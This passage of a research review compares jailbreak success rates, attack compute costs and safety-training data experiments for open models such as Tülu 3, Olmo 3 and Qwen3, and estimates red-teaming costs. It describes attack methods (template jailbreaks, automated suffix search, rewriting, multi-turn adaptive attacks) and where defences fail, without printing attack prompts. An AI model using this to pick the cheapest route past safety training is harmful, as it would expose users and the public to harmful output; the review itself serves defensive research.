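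They argue that counting tries is misleading because a try can cost far more computing in one attack than in another. They therefore count arithmetic operations. Running a model with $N$ parameters over $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about $2NL$ operations, and calculating how to change the input takes roughly twice as many again. The cost of a try includes the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge that checks the answer. The attack on request $i$ stops after $m_i$ tries, either because one succeeds or because the attacker reaches the limit of $\lambda$ tries. If try $j$ on that request costs $c_{i,j}$, the average cost over $n$ requests is

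$$\bar C(\lambda)=\frac{(c_{1,1}+\dots+c_{1,m_1})+\dots+(c_{n,1}+\dots+c_{n,m_n})}{n}.$$

Plotting the attack success rate against the computing spent on the attack gives a curve for each model and attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise each curve by the amount of computing at which half of the requests have succeeded. They also calculate how much success an attacker gains on average for the computing spent.

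The attack success rates within ten tries were:

| Model | Automated search | Rewriting by another model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tülu 3 8B after RLVR | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% |

The base model's ASR provides the starting point for the share-closed formula, which the 2023 comparisons lacked. With a target ASR of zero, the model had closed 50% to 69% of the distance after SFT, depending on the attack, but 10% to 46% by the end of training.

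DPO made the model easier to break with all three attacks. RLVR had a large effect only on template attacks, which fits the developers' own results on handwritten jailbreaks. Ehghaghi and colleagues found the same overall pattern on JailbreakBench, although that test shares some requests with HarmBench.

Template attacks also needed less compute after each training stage. They took 52 trillion operations to succeed on half of the requests after SFT, 41 trillion after DPO and 26 trillion after RLVR. The other two attacks never reached half against the SFT checkpoint. Because all the Tülu 3 checkpoints are the same size, compute mostly reflects the number of tries and adds little information beyond the ASR, but it is more useful for comparing attacks. Against the finished model, the automated search needed about 20 times as much compute as templates to succeed on half of the requests.

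The absolute compute totals in Ehghaghi and colleagues need some caution. By their formula, an 8B judge uses 32 trillion operations to read about 2,000 tokens, the typical length they give. Yet they report a total of only 9 trillion operations for template attacks to succeed on half of the requests to the base model. The success rates don't depend on these totals.

A bigger problem is the judge, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that received at most the first 1,500 characters of each answer. It counted one example as a success even though rewriting had turned the original request into a question about how to download open-source software, and the model gave a harmless answer. The success rates for rewriting are therefore probably too high. The judge may also flag later checkpoints' answers more readily if they are longer or more detailed. But these errors are unlikely to explain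 the whole drop, because templates and the automated search keep the original request, and Lambert and colleagues found a similar decline with a different judge.

### Model size and extra safety training

Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested whether larger models are harder to break. The automated search needed 20 times as much computing to succeed on half of the requests with the 7B version of Qwen2.5 as with the 0.5B version, mostly because a model about 15 times as large takes more computing to run. Template attacks needed less than three times as much computing on the larger model, and their ASR fell only from 99% to 94%. A small team therefore can't expect a somewhat larger base model to give much protection against attacks that take little computing.

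Publishing a model's weights can also help attackers break other models. The automated search had no access to Qwen3-8B's weights, but text it found using the 0.5B model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B.

Adding reinforcement learning aimed at safety had mixed results in Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. Compared with the ordinary Qwen3-4B, the attack success rate fell from 98% to 75% for rewriting, hardly changed for templates, and nearly doubled for the automated search, from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used attacks written in natural language, while the automated search produces strings that look nothing like them.

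The protection also varied by subject. Template attacks needed about a fifth as much compute to succeed on half of the cybercrime requests as on half of the harassment requests. Alibaba is not a small team, but its Qwen3-4B-SafeRL shows that late-stage safety training can miss whole types of attack and even make one of them more effective.

### The audit of Olmo 3

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested all twelve 7B checkpoints of Olmo 3 and three proprietary models. They used 436 requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of harm, and 1,200 public prompts from AILuminate, a test from MLCommons. Each model gave one answer per prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the final answers as safe or unsafe.

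| Model | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 3.2% |
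| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.8% | 4.3% |

SFT removed most of the unsafe answers in both branches, and DPO then increased them on both AILuminate and SORRY-Bench. From SFT to the end of training, the Instruct model's rate of unsafe answers on AILuminate doubled. Its rise on SORRY-Bench from 3.0% to 3.9% could be noise, because Latif and colleagues got those same two rates when they tested the same SFT checkpoint twice. But with SORRY-Bench's own judge, which is much stricter, the rate rose from 14.2% to 24.1%, an increase too large to dismiss as noise.

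On SORRY-Bench, the final Instruct model is about as safe as the proprietary models. On AILuminate, it gives unsafe answers two to four times as often as they do, although the SFT checkpoint came close to Claude Sonnet 5. So an open recipe can match proprietary models on one test of plainly harmful requests and still lag on another. The proprietary models' rates also partly reflect filtering. For about a fifth of the prompts, GPT-5.5 returned nothing or its provider blocked the request, and Latif and colleagues counted all of these cases as safe.

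Neither test measures over-refusal. The researchers also tried 20 ways of rewording the SORRY-Bench requests on other models, and some small models complied much more often. Qwen2.5-1.5B's compliance rose from 13% to 92% under the most effective rewording. They didn't test Olmo 3 this way, so it could have a similar weakness despite its low compliance rates on the original requests.

The finished Think model gave unsafe answers more often than the finished Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. The two branches had different training data and goals, so the extra reasoning may not be the cause. Latif and colleagues tested reasoning more directly with Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. Turning reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe answers at all four sizes they tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, though the increase for the largest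 model could be due to chance. Reasoning could therefore account for some of the Think branch's higher rates.

### Why safety falls after fine-tuning

Safety may fall in the later stages because they leave it out, and the model drifts away from its earlier habits as it learns other things. If so, models that change more should lose more safety. Tülu 3 offers some support for this. Lambert and colleagues report that the 70B model's behaviour changed very little during RLVR, and its safety score fell by only 0.7 points, compared with 1.7 for the 8B model. But drift doesn't explain why the 405B model became slightly safer during RLVR, or why Olmo 3's Think branch became safer during reinforcement learning.

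DPO may also directly train the model to comply with harmful requests. In an invented example, a refusal of a disguised harmful request gets 1 for helpfulness, 2 for instruction following, and 5 each for honesty and truthfulness, a mean of 3.25. An answer that complies and gets 4 on all four criteria has a higher mean, so it becomes the preferred answer. GPT-4o may well have rated refusals higher than this, even without a harmlessness criterion. The preference pairs are public, so researchers could count how often the preferred answer was the harmful one.

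Ehghaghi and colleagues blame the narrow range of attacks in the DPO data and the all-or-nothing rewards of RLVR, but they test neither explanation.

How developers choose between versions can also affect safety. Safety is one of the twelve tests in Tülu 3's overall average. Between SFT and DPO, the 8B model's gain in chat raised that average by 1.8 points, while its loss of safety lowered it by only 0.5. Lambert and colleagues added more CoCoNot prompts to one version of the DPO data, but that version ranked tenth of 14 on the overall average and they didn't use it. They then picked the final 8B checkpoint from the RLVR run by its scores on MATH and IFEval. A team that chose versions this way could lose safety unintentionally, even if a safer version with nearly the same helpfulness was available.

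Some of the loss may be worth accepting. The 8B model's better XSTest score suggests that the SFT checkpoint was too cautious with harmless requests, and correcting that can also lower refusal rates on harmful ones. But the 26-point drop on handwritten jailbreaks is much too large for this correction to be the main cause.

The RL-Zero models, which had no earlier safety training to lose, show how much the effect of reinforcement learning on safety depends on the task. Latif and colleagues found that training on general tasks raised the rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench from the base model's 39.0% to 55.7%. Training on maths lowered it slightly to 35.1%, and training on precise instructions cut it to 10.3%. A model that learns to give better answers in general will probably give better answers to harmful requests too. The low rate after training on precise instructions is harder to explain.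 It may not come from refusals, because an answer with no useful harmful content also counts as safe.

### How far two recipes can be generalised

All three sizes of Tülu 3 and both main branches of Olmo 3 became less safe during DPO. If DPO were equally likely to help or hurt safety, all five would decline only about 3% of the time. But the same institute built all five with similar methods, so they are closer to one or two independent results than to five.

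All five models also started DPO after SFT had already made them fairly safe, so their safety had more room to fall than to rise. A recipe with little safety data in SFT and many safety pairs in DPO could easily show the opposite pattern. The declines are therefore evidence only about DPO with data chosen mainly for helpfulness. Zephyr's developers expected that adding red-teaming examples to DPO would make their model safer, and the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 results give no reason to doubt that.

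The most important result for the safety-lag hypothesis is that SFT made these models much safer at little cost, using mostly existing data. In later stages, chat performance improved but safety declined somewhat, so a team that judges progress only by chat scores could create a safety lag.

It is still unclear whether the finished Tülu 3 lags under attack, because Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't attack any proprietary model or any costly assistant built on the same base. The obvious comparison would be Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares Tülu 3's base model and comes from a company that can spend far more on safety. The researchers used it only as a judge.

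## Training experiments that vary the amount and kind of safety data

Researchers can test what safety data does by starting from one base model and changing only the training examples. Released models differ in too many other ways for comparisons between them to show this. In the training experiments, a model needs very little data to learn to refuse direct harmful requests. Resistance to jailbreaks takes more data and depends heavily on which jailbreaks that data covers.

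### Small doses of refusals

In an early experiment of this kind, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, the predecessor of Llama 2 7B, on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples began as questions that paid testers had written to provoke harmful answers from an Anthropic model. GPT-3.5 turned these into instructions and wrote safe responses, mostly refusals, which the researchers checked by hand. Training ran on two workstation GPUs.

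Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples began to reduce harmfulness, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The safety data didn't make the model less helpful. On part of AlpacaEval, its win rate was 30% without safety data and 33% with 2,000 safety examples, a difference small enough to be noise. Results were similar for LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B.

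The model trained on 2,000 safety examples became prone to over-refusal, responding too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues suspect this happened because their training data contained too few harmless prompts that look harmful. AlpacaEval evidently did not detect the problem.

The protection also depended on how the training examples were worded. Safety examples written as questions ("How do I break into a house?") protected less well against harmful instructions ("Write a guide to breaking into a house") than examples written as instructions. Jailbreaks change the form of a request much more than this. Bianchi and colleagues didn't test any, but they expected expert attackers to find some that worked.

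### How researchers generated WildJailbreak

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities, introduced WildJailbreak, a much larger set of safety data that Tülu 3 later drew on. It contains about 262,000 examples of four types:

| Type of request | Examples | Response in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, harmful | 50,050 | Refusal |
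| Direct, harmless but harmful-looking | 50,050 | Helpful answer |
| Disguised, harmful | 82,728 | Refusal |
| Disguised, harmless | 78,706 | Helpful answer |

The researchers took their disguises from real users. They searched two public collections of chatbot conversations and found almost 17,000 prompts that a moderation filter had flagged and that got a harmful answer from Tulu 2 7B, a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these prompts and identified 35 tactics, such as setting the request in a fictional world. GPT-4 then searched the rest for these tactics and new ones. It found about 105,000 instances, which the researchers grouped into 5,700 distinct tactics.

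GPT-4 also wrote the direct harmful requests, spread over 13 kinds of risk, and GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals. GPT-4 or Mixtral then disguised the requests by rewriting each one with two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Classifiers discarded rewrites that had drifted off topic or were no longer harmful. The researchers paired each remaining rewrite with the refusal already written for the direct version. They built the disguised harmless requests in a similar way from the direct harmless ones, and GPT-3.5 answered them.

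Language models therefore wrote nearly all of the data, and people mainly supplied the disguises, without being asked to.

### What each type of data teaches

To test the data, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the Tulu 2 mix, a public collection of general training data. They first removed the mix's refusals, because some were followed by the requested answer. They then added 200,000 WildJailbreak examples, 50,000 of each type, and repeated the training with only some of the types.

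The table gives attack success rates for three kinds of harmful prompts and over-refusal rates for two kinds of harmless prompts. The direct requests come from HarmBench. The "handwritten templates" are well-known jailbreaks that the researchers combined with HarmBench requests.

| Training data | ASR, direct | ASR, WildJailbreak disguises | ASR, handwritten templates | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, disguised harmless |
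|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Tulu 2 mix | 20.8% | 60.4% | 49.7% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Mix without refusals | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| + all four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| + direct only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| + disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| + harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| + disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 54.8% |

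All four types together made the model much safer in every respect, and its chat scores stayed about level. Compared with the standard mix, its MT-Bench score rose from 5.87 to 6.29 and its AlpacaEval win rate from 72.7% to 74.6%. Its scores for knowledge and maths fell by a point or less.

Models easily learned to refuse direct requests. Even the stray refusals in the standard mix, some of them self-contradictory, seem to account for a drop in ASR from 59.1% to 20.8%. Adding only direct examples lowered it to 1.9%. A test of direct requests alone would have ranked this model safest, even though it still complied with 57.5% of the disguised requests.

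A model trained only on disguised examples had the opposite weakness. It resisted disguised requests but complied with a fifth of the direct ones, so training on one kind does not fully protect against the other.

Leaving out the harmless examples caused severe over-refusal only on disguised prompts. The model trained on harmful examples refused 54.4% of the disguised harmless prompts but 10.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. A developer who tested only with XSTest would have missed most of the problem. The 10.0% is far below the rate of over 50% that Bianchi and colleagues found with 2,000 refusals. The two experiments differ in several ways, but the later one used much more general data, which may have limited over-refusal.

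The harmless examples also seem to make a model more robust. Handwritten templates succeeded 16.0% of the time when the disguised training examples included both harmful and harmless ones, and 44.3% of the time when they were all harmful, even though the second model had an ASR of only 1.0% on WildJailbreak's own disguises. That model had probably learned to refuse anything written in WildJailbreak's style without understanding the request, which doesn't help against templates written in another style. A model trained on both kinds can't rely on style, because the harmless examples share it. Each row comes from a single training run, but a gap of 28 points is too large to attribute to chance.

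Adding three existing public safety-training sets to the mix without refusals raised the ASR on direct requests from 59.1% to 66.0%. *WildTeaming at Scale* suggests that this is because two of the sets contain pairs of answers made for preference training, in which the preferred answer is better than the other but may still be poor. Bianchi and colleagues avoided one of the same sets for a similar reason. Adding a lot of safety data may therefore not make a model safer if the answers in it are poor.

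### How much data it takes

The researchers also varied the amount of WildJailbreak data, mixing all four types in equal parts with 150,000 general examples:

| WildJailbreak examples | ASR, direct | ASR, WildJailbreak disguises | ASR, handwritten templates | Over-refusal, disguised harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2% | 72.5% | 74.7% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 6.9% | 9.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% | 3.6% |
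| 20,000 | 4.4% | 4.6% | 23.0% | 3.6% |
| 40,000 | 4.4% | 4.5% | 12.3% | 2.4% |
| 60,000 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 14.3% | 3.2% |

The first 2,000 safety examples produced 93% of the total reduction on direct requests and 90% on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, but only 68% on handwritten templates. Over-refusal was highest with these 2,000 examples and fell as more were added, whereas it rose with more safety data in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, which had few harmless prompts that look harmful. Chat scores hardly changed with the amount of safety data.

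The results on handwritten templates stopped improving beyond 40,000 examples. The test has 300 prompts, so a rate near 14% has a standard error of about two points, and the true rates in the last two rows could easily be equal. The model trained on five times as many WildJailbreak examples (200,000) and twice as much general data also scored 14.0%.

Adding more examples of direct requests helped even less against disguised ones. After training on 2,000 examples with only direct requests, 64.0% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests succeeded, and after training on 60,000, 57.0% still did. Training on 2,000 disguised examples lowered that rate to 10.8%.

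### Test prompts from the same generator

The lowest numbers in these tables should be read most cautiously, because the disguised test prompts came from the same generator as the training data and used the same collection of tactics. The researchers swapped some common phrases for synonyms and kept only prompts that had broken at least one weak model, but the test still mostly measures whether a model recognises a familiar kind of disguise. Four versions of GPT-4 scored between 29.5% and 38.6% on it, compared with 1.7% for the fine-tuned 7B model. This doesn't mean that the 7B model was about twenty times as robust, because it had trained on 100,000 examples in the same style, while the test was unfamiliar to GPT-4.

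The handwritten templates are a better test because they come from another source. They may not be entirely new to the model, though, because the researchers collected their tactics from real chats, where users often paste in well-known templates.

In another experiment, they trained a model on existing data built around handwritten templates. Its ASR fell from 66.0% to 27.3% on the template test, but only from 71.0% to 68.3% on WildJailbreak's disguises. Training on WildJailbreak helped on both tests and worked better against the templates than the template data did. The two datasets also differ in size and answer quality, so the variety of disguises may not be the only reason. Still, this is about the most direct evidence in the experiment that training on a broad set of disguises protects against attacks from other sources and training on a narrow set doesn't.

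All of these tests used fixed prompts. In a later test that gave attackers up to ten tries per request, jailbreak templates succeeded against Tülu 3 8B on half of the requests even immediately after SFT, although its training data included WildJailbreak.

### Adversarial training of Zephyr

Adversarial training generates new attacks against the model as it learns, so the data targets the model's current weaknesses, whereas WildJailbreak's prompts stay fixed. Mazeika and colleagues added an adversarial training method called R2D2 to the SFT stage of Zephyr's recipe.

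The resulting model was far more robust than Zephyr, but it is hard to tell how much helpfulness it lost. On MT-Bench, it scored above Koala 13B, an early low-budget assistant, and close to Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, but ordinary Zephyr scored substantially higher. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the comparison with Zephyr is unfair because ordinary Zephyr had also been through DPO and the robust version had not. DPO raised Tülu 3's chat scores a great deal, so it could explain much of the difference here. Testing this would require applying DPO to the robust model, then measuring its chat score and how much of its robustness remained.

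### Repair with 30 prompts

More recent methods are meant to make an already trained assistant safer with very little data. According to Latif and colleagues, STAR-1 fine-tunes a model on 1,000 curated examples of reasoning about safety. Bianchi and colleagues found a similar number of examples effective in 2023.

Latif and colleagues' own method, ESPG, needs only 30 prompts, half of them harmful, and no example answers. At each step, it makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to their weights and has them answer training prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 grades the answers, giving credit for refusing harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones. The method then moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that did well, while a second term pulls them back towards their starting values. The model also gets an instruction to behave safely during training, but not during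 testing.

They tried this on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-3B. On 200 harmful prompts from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, with eight answers to each, the share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. The model's score on 200 maths problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning on 1,000 prompts barely changed the unsafe rate and lowered the maths score to 88.0%, but the two setups differed too much for a fair comparison.

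The original Qwen2.5-3B had an unsafe rate of 10.5% on the same prompts. ESPG therefore brought VibeThinker back to roughly the rate it had before its reasoning training. Restoring safe behavior that a model once had may well take less data than teaching it for the first time, so this result is weak evidence about how much data a base model would need.

The evidence has other limits. Latif and colleagues trained one model once, used the same judge for training and testing, and had checked earlier versions of the method on the same 200 prompts. They didn't measure over-refusal. Their main test used fixed requests and no adaptive attacks.

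Training on the thirty prompts still generated 90,000 answers, and a proprietary model had to grade them all. Using so few prompts saves the work of writing them, but not the computing or the grading.

### Removing data that weakens refusals

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) removed ordinary training examples that seem to make a model less safe, rather than adding safety data. Such examples usually look harmless, so Reddy and colleagues judged each one by how training on it would change the model, not by its subject.

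Training on an example $z$ moves the weights $\theta$ a small step $\eta$ against the gradient $g_z$, the direction that would most increase the model's error on that example. If $g_u$ is the gradient for an unsafe answer $u$, the step changes the model's error $L_u$ on that answer to about

$$L_u(\theta-\eta g_z)\approx L_u(\theta)-\eta\,(g_z\cdot g_u).$$

When the product $g_z\cdot g_u$ is large and positive, training on the harmless-looking example also makes the unsafe answer more likely. Reddy and colleagues computed compressed versions of these gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3's SFT data and compared them with the gradients for 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset. They dropped the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of the unsafe answers and called the remainder SafeTulu. Computing the gradients for Tülu 3's examples took an hour on eight GPUs, about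 4% of the GPU time for Tülu 3 8B's SFT run.

The researchers fine-tuned four small models on the full data and on SafeTulu, then attacked them with two methods. The first searched automatically for text to add to a request. In the second, another model opened a conversation with innocent questions and rewrote them when the target refused.

| Model | Automated search, full data | Automated search, SafeTulu | Adaptive conversation, full data | Adaptive conversation, SafeTulu |
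|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 37.0% | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 30.3% | 42.7% | 39.7% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 41.3% | 47.0% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 7.0% | 41.7% | 37.7% |

These figures are averages over three training runs. The attack success rate fell in all eight comparisons, and neither attack was used to select the data. Over-refusal and scores for knowledge, maths, coding and instruction following stayed close to those of the models trained on all the data.

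But the improvement is modest, and the adaptive conversation still succeeded on more than a third of requests against every model. For Llama 3.1 8B, part of the gain against the automated search did not come from choosing the right examples, because removing a random 20% of the data also lowered the ASR, from 11.7% to 9.7%. A filter that had a language model judge each example's content had little effect on the three smallest models.

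The method also removed 39% of the WildJailbreak examples and 41% of those from WildGuardMix, the other main source of safety data in Tülu 3, including some plain refusals. The models still became more robust to these two attacks. Much of that data may be redundant, which would fit the plateau after 40,000 examples. Reddy and colleagues didn't report how well the models refused direct requests, where a loss of refusals would be easiest to see.

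They also found that the filter more often removed simple coding tasks, story-like arithmetic problems and maths solutions in which a program had crashed. They suggest that short, direct answers may teach a general habit of complying immediately.

### Generated attacks in rounds

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines many attacks with repeated training. It put four finished open-weight models through rounds of three stages each.

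In the first stage, three automated methods attack the current model, starting from harmful requests in WildJailbreak, and the system keeps only the attacks that succeed. Next, it trains briefly on about 500 successful attacks from each source with several safety training methods and picks the most promising combinations. It then trains on the full data and accepts a new version only if it is safer and has dropped no more than three points below the original model in either instruction following or willingness to answer harmless prompts. The next round attacks the accepted version. The process stops when no candidate passes, which happened after one to three successful rounds.

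The final test includes an adaptive attack that the system never used in training. One model plans up to ten approaches to a request, and another carries them out in conversations of up to seven turns. The table gives results before and after training. The example counts are totals across all stages, so they include an example again each time a later stage reused it.

| Model | Training examples | ASR, HarmBench | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, unseen adaptive attack | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
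|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 26,893 | 3.75% → 0% | 11.05% → 0.45% | 80.50% → 16.98% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 22,769 | 53.50% → 3.00% | 85.15% → 2.60% | 100% → 27.67% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25,200 | 33.25% → 2.00% | 35.15% → 0.70% | 98.74% → 37.74% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 6,716 | 0.25% → 0.25% | 2.10% → 0.35% | 64.78% → 43.40% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

The average attack success rate fell from 86% to 31%, the best result against an unfamiliar adaptive attack in any of these experiments. The same attack succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four leading models tested, and up to 85% against the others (Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3). At least against this attack, training on fewer than 30,000 examples can make an open-weight model more robust than the leading proprietary ones.

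Helpfulness held up for three of the four models. Ministral lost five points on a test of difficult science questions and three on a broader knowledge test.

Some features of the evaluation probably make the results look better than they are. The judge grades answers from 1 to 5 and counts only a 5 as a successful attack, so an answer with clearly prohibited content can score 4 and pass as safe. The same judge picked the attacks used in training. Zheng and colleagues used some of the XSTest prompts to choose between versions and report only one run per model. An attack designed for the finished models could also succeed much more often than one that existed beforehand.

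All four models were also finished assistants before ReSI began, not low-budget models built from scratch, and two already refused nearly every HarmBench request.

### Which kind of safety needs breadth

ReSI's comparison with a simpler method, A3, separates cheap safety from the harder kind. A3 fine-tunes a model on pairs of harmful and harmless requests that look alike, much as WildJailbreak does. These are the average attack success rates for the same four models:

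| Training | HarmBench requests | Unseen adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 86.0% |
| A3 | 3.1% | 68.9% |
| ReSI | 1.3% | 31.4% |

A3 already achieved most of the possible reduction in attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench. ReSI lowered ASR beyond A3 by less than two points on HarmBench, but by 37 points on the adaptive attack. The difference between the two tests is clearest for Ministral, whose ASR after A3 was only 6.5% on HarmBench but still 95.6% under the adaptive attack.

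In these experiments, one or two thousand examples with good answers are enough to teach a model to refuse direct harmful requests, provided they include harmless requests that look harmful. Teaching it to resist a known family of disguises is nearly as easy once someone has collected examples of that family. A small team that tests only with direct requests, or with requests from the same source as its training data, can easily conclude that its model is robust when it isn't.

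Resistance to unfamiliar and adaptive attacks does seem to need breadth in the training data, but the experiments support this less firmly. ReSI differs from A3 in several ways at once. It uses more kinds of attack, aims them at the current model, repeats the process and sometimes adds reinforcement learning. Safin-1 had only a single round of A3-style training on WildJailbreak prompts, with no other source of attacks, and still did 15 points better than A3. That gain can't have come from a wider range of attacks. But Safin-1 also improved least. Its ASR on the adaptive attack fell by a third, compared with 62% to 79% for the three models that went through two or three rounds with other sources of attacks.

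A cleaner experiment would keep the number of training examples fixed and vary only the number of tactics they contain. WildJailbreak draws on 5,700 tactics, so researchers could train one model on examples that use 50 of them and another on the same number of examples that use all of them, then test both on attacks absent from either training set. If the second model did no better, that would cast doubt on the proposed explanation that breadth is the expensive part of safety training.

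## What adversarial data has cost those who collected it

Even if resisting unfamiliar attacks requires broad adversarial data, this makes safety expensive only if the data costs a lot to collect. Large laboratories often report how many examples they collected and how many testers they used, but seldom what they paid, so most dollar figures for their safety work are outside estimates. The best-documented prices come from a 2022 Anthropic project and from public contests.

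### What laboratories have disclosed

*Llama 2* (2023) gives an unusually full count of the human labour behind Llama-2-chat, but not what it cost. Annotators compared 1,418,091 pairs of answers, counting helpfulness and safety together, and Meta collected 27,540 written examples for supervised fine-tuning. More than 350 people took part in red-teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, law and election fraud.

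In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, Nathan Lambert, one of Tülu 3's developers, estimates that all of Llama 2's post-training cost $10–20 million and that Llama 3.1's cost more than $50 million, with a team of about 200 people. He also estimates that one human preference label costs $5–20. At that price, Meta's comparisons alone would have cost $7–28 million.

Most of that money probably went to helpfulness. In one experiment, Meta trained on about 900,000 helpfulness samples and up to 100,000 safety samples. If each sample needed one human label at Lambert's prices, the helpfulness data cost $4.5–18 million and the safety data $0.5–2 million. Red-teaming would add only $1.75 million to the total, even if 350 people each worked 100 hours at $50 an hour.

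Successful attacks took longer to find as the model improved. Meta's red-teamers at first found 1.8 prompts per person per hour that made the 7B model break its safety rules. After several rounds of training they found 0.45, so the labour per successful attack rose from 33 minutes to more than two hours.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports what Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers for 38,961 attacks on its models. Most received $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack, and a few received $20 an hour. At the per-attack rate, the dataset cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000, not counting platform fees and staff time. The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, so each success cost around $5.

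Paying workers was a more reliable way to get many attacks than to get good ones. Some workers reused one template many times, changing the target group and first letter in a request for insulting terms. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Reviewers of a sample of 1,000 attacks often disagreed about which had succeeded. Anthropic staff also found successful types of attack missing from the dataset, including asking the model to play a malevolent character.

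Meta had similar trouble with data quality a few years later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta got most of its safety data from outside vendors, found errors and inconsistencies in it, and built AI tools to help check it. Safe behaviour in English didn't carry over well to other languages, so Meta had to collect data for each one. Its 8B model also needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70B model to reach similar safety, which is a disadvantage for small teams because they mostly train small models.

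Spending on expert testing is even harder to find. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous uses such as cyberattacks. None of the published cost figures includes those fees.

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by ddkang, estimates that labelling human data of every kind cost 3.1 times as much as training compute in 2024. The ratio is probably too high for any one model, because it compares the total revenue of labelling companies with the final training costs of a few leading models and leaves out the compute those labs spent on experiments.

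### What contest prizes leave out

Public contests look cheap. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes across 19 challenges since September 2024, or about 12 cents for each of the 8.5 million conversations participants held with 147 models.

Gray Swan's 2025 contest on AI agents, co-sponsored by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had a prize pool of $171,800. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues report 1.8 million attacks, of which over 60,000 succeeded. The prize money comes to about 10 cents per attack and just under $3 per successful attack.

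These prices are low mainly because most of the labour is unpaid. Only 161 of the thousands of participants in the 2025 contest won money. Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers* describes a security engineer who earned $10,000 in almost a year from more than 1,000 challenges, or less than $10 each.

Gray Swan's November 2026 contest suggests how much labour prize totals leave out. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and only 1,179 of them broke a model. If each message took one minute, the total was 95,000 hours. At $20 an hour, that would cost $1.9 million, while Gray Swan's total prizes have passed $1 million. The true figure could be much lower if many participants pasted or automated their messages.

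The prize figures also exclude the cost of the platform, the model calls and the staff who judge and study the attacks. CAISI, the UK's AISI and several laboratories jointly analysed data from one large contest, so public agencies paid part of that cost.

Before a team can train on successful attacks, it also needs safe responses to them and harmless prompts that resemble them. The 2025 contest had a prize for reporting over-refusals, which should have produced some of these harmless prompts, but most of its prizes were for breaking models.

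### How much small teams can reuse

Lambert estimates that Tülu 3 cost more than $1 million, although the Allen Institute for AI bought no human data for it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training* puts the team at 10 to 15 people, so most of the money probably went to salaries and experiments.

Training on safety data that already exists costs very little. If Tülu 3's safety examples are of average length, they account for about 12% of the 8B model's SFT run, or $45 at $2 per GPU-hour.

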